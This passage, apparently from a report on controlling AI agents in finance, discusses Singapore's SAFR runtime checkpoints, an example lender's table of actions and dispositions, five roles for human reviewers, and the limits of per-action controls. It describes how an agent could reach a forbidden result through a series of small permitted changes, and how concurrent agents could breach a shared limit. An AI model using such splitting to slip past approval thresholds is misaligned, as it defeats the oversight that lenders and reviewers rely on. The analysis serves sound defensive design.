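A firm can control what an agent does even if it cannot learn how the agent decides. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision and its execution, where the system records the intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. Software confirms that the agent is on the firm's register, then finds the rules that apply. The disposition engine then chooses one of four outcomes: block the action, send it to a person, let it proceed, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. The system records every result in a tamper-evident log.

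Suppose the transaction feed has missed an applicant's second account. The example lender's agent finds the account in a bank statement and proposes raising the applicant's monthly income figure from £1,700 to £2,450. Changes of more than £100 need approval, so the checkpoint sends the proposal to a reviewer along with the statement. The table shows how the lender might treat other actions.

| Action by the agent | Outcome | Reason |
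|---|---|---|
| Ask an applicant for a document | Proceed | A mistake costs little |
| Change monthly income by up to £100 | Proceed, with a flag | The odds of default change by only about 5% |
| Change monthly income by more than £100 | Send to a person | The change could easily reverse the decision |
| Approve a loan of up to £5,000 | Proceed, with a flag; pay out the next day | A reviewer has time to cancel |
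| Change the account that receives the loan | Send to a person, who phones the applicant | The lender may never recover the money |
| Change the cut-off or a business rule | Block | Every later applicant would be affected |

All of these rules depend on the size of an action and whether the lender can undo it, not on how the language model works.

A reviewer who approves an action because the agent's reason for it sounds sensible is relying on the least dependable part of the record. According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce the record itself or by having a gateway intercept the instructions the agent sends to other systems. A gateway seems safer because it doesn't rely on the agent to report its own instructions.

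SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS has not committed to making it mandatory. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need on agents, beyond its October guidelines (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

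### Five roles for the person

Mills describes how a person's role changes as AI takes over more of a task. The table uses the review's examples from work on money laundering. The last column adds what the person can still check.

| Person's role | Example | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's file | The file itself |
| Collaborator | An investigator and AI build a case file together | Each step, as it happens |
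| Consultant | AI sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate; people set the level of risk to accept | A sample of the alerts that AI ranked low |
| Approver | AI investigates and drafts a report of suspicious activity; an analyst approves the filing | The evidence in the draft, but not what AI left out |
| Observer | AI changes how it looks for crime and pursues investigations; people monitor it | Results and records, afterwards |

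A reviewer who approves an agent's actions is "in the loop", and one who only observes them is "on the loop". Under a framework like SAFR, the same reviewer can do both. At the example lender, the reviewer approves large changes to an applicant's income and only observes small ones.

Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first and to put stronger controls on actions that are valuable or important to a customer. The review adds that a firm that puts a person in the loop must also decide what that person should do, what they see, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge.

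The five roles measure how much people have delegated, not how much they understand. Mills notes that adding AI to a loan assessment that is already automatic hardly changes anyone's role. If the example lender replaced its scorecard with a language model, its overseers would keep the same role but could no longer work out which applicants the system would refuse.

### Whether limits make understanding unnecessary

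Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* argues for relying on limits. Even a perfectly assessed model can take a forbidden action once it is in use, so a firm needs assurance about each action as well as about the model. If software makes forbidden actions impossible, the firm can calculate the worst outcome without knowing anything about the model. For example, if the example lender's agent can approve at most 20 loans of £5,000 a day, and each default loses the lender £4,600, one day's approvals can lose at most £92,000.

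Bank managers already limit the size of the loans a new employee may approve, and they do so without first studying how the employee thinks. Limits also still apply after a vendor updates its model overnight, when knowledge of the old model may become useless. *The Agentic Regulator* argues that existing model-risk frameworks assume fixed, well-specified algorithms that a firm can validate once. That assumption may make limits more attractive to US banks, since SR 26-2 excludes agents and the OCC's framework creates no expectations.

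But limits on single actions cannot stop harm made up of permitted actions. Refusing an applicant is permitted, so a checkpoint that examined one application at a time would let through every refusal behind the gap of about 21 points in New York. To find the gap, someone has to suspect that the neighbourhood matters and compare many decisions. The £92,000 limit also applies only to one day, so if defaults take six months to appear, the possible loss grows to more than £16 million.

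An agent can also reach a forbidden result through a series of small steps. The Paypers describes this as a risk of "inappropriate sequences of actions". The example lender lets its agent change income by up to £100 without approval. Five such changes would raise the monthly income of the applicant with 40% credit use from £2,000 to £2,500, which is enough for a loan. Limiting the total change for each applicant would prevent this, but only someone who had foreseen the problem would write the rule that way.

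Other failures appear only when several systems interact. *From Tasks to Teams* reports tests of groups of agents on financial and shopping tasks with six models. The tests exposed problems that ordinary performance scores did not reveal, including outdated information, timing conflicts between agents and failures when connected software was under strain. Suppose two payment agents share a daily limit of £100,000, of which £60,000 remains. If both check the remaining amount at the same time and each pays out £60,000, they exceed the limit by £60,000, although each payment passed its own check.

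In its national guidance on agents, the Singapore government agency IMDA advises firms to understand the risks of an agent's actions before choosing boundaries, such as which tools the agent may use. Those risks depend on what the agent can do, how far people can reverse its actions and how much it decides alone.

This understanding differs from knowing a scorecard's weights. The person who limits the total change in income needs to know that the agent can repeat an action and that the score depends on income, but not why the language model prefers one figure to another. With limits in place, overseers can therefore do without much knowledge of the model's logic, but they still need to know how the whole system fails.

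Firms can get some of that knowledge by testing the agent in different scenarios before launch. The example lender could give its agent two statements that disagree, a file with a missing page, or a payment system that stops responding halfway through a transfer. The lender would need to repeat each test, because an agent that passes once may fail the next time. If the agent pays twice in 5% of payment-system failures, staff need to run that test 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one double payment.

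Staff will still miss scenarios they don't think of, so the lender has reason to begin with narrow limits. It could first require approval for every change of income, then allow small changes without approval once reviewers had checked 300 in a row and found no errors, as with the sample of automatic approvals. The count would have to restart whenever the vendor replaced the model.
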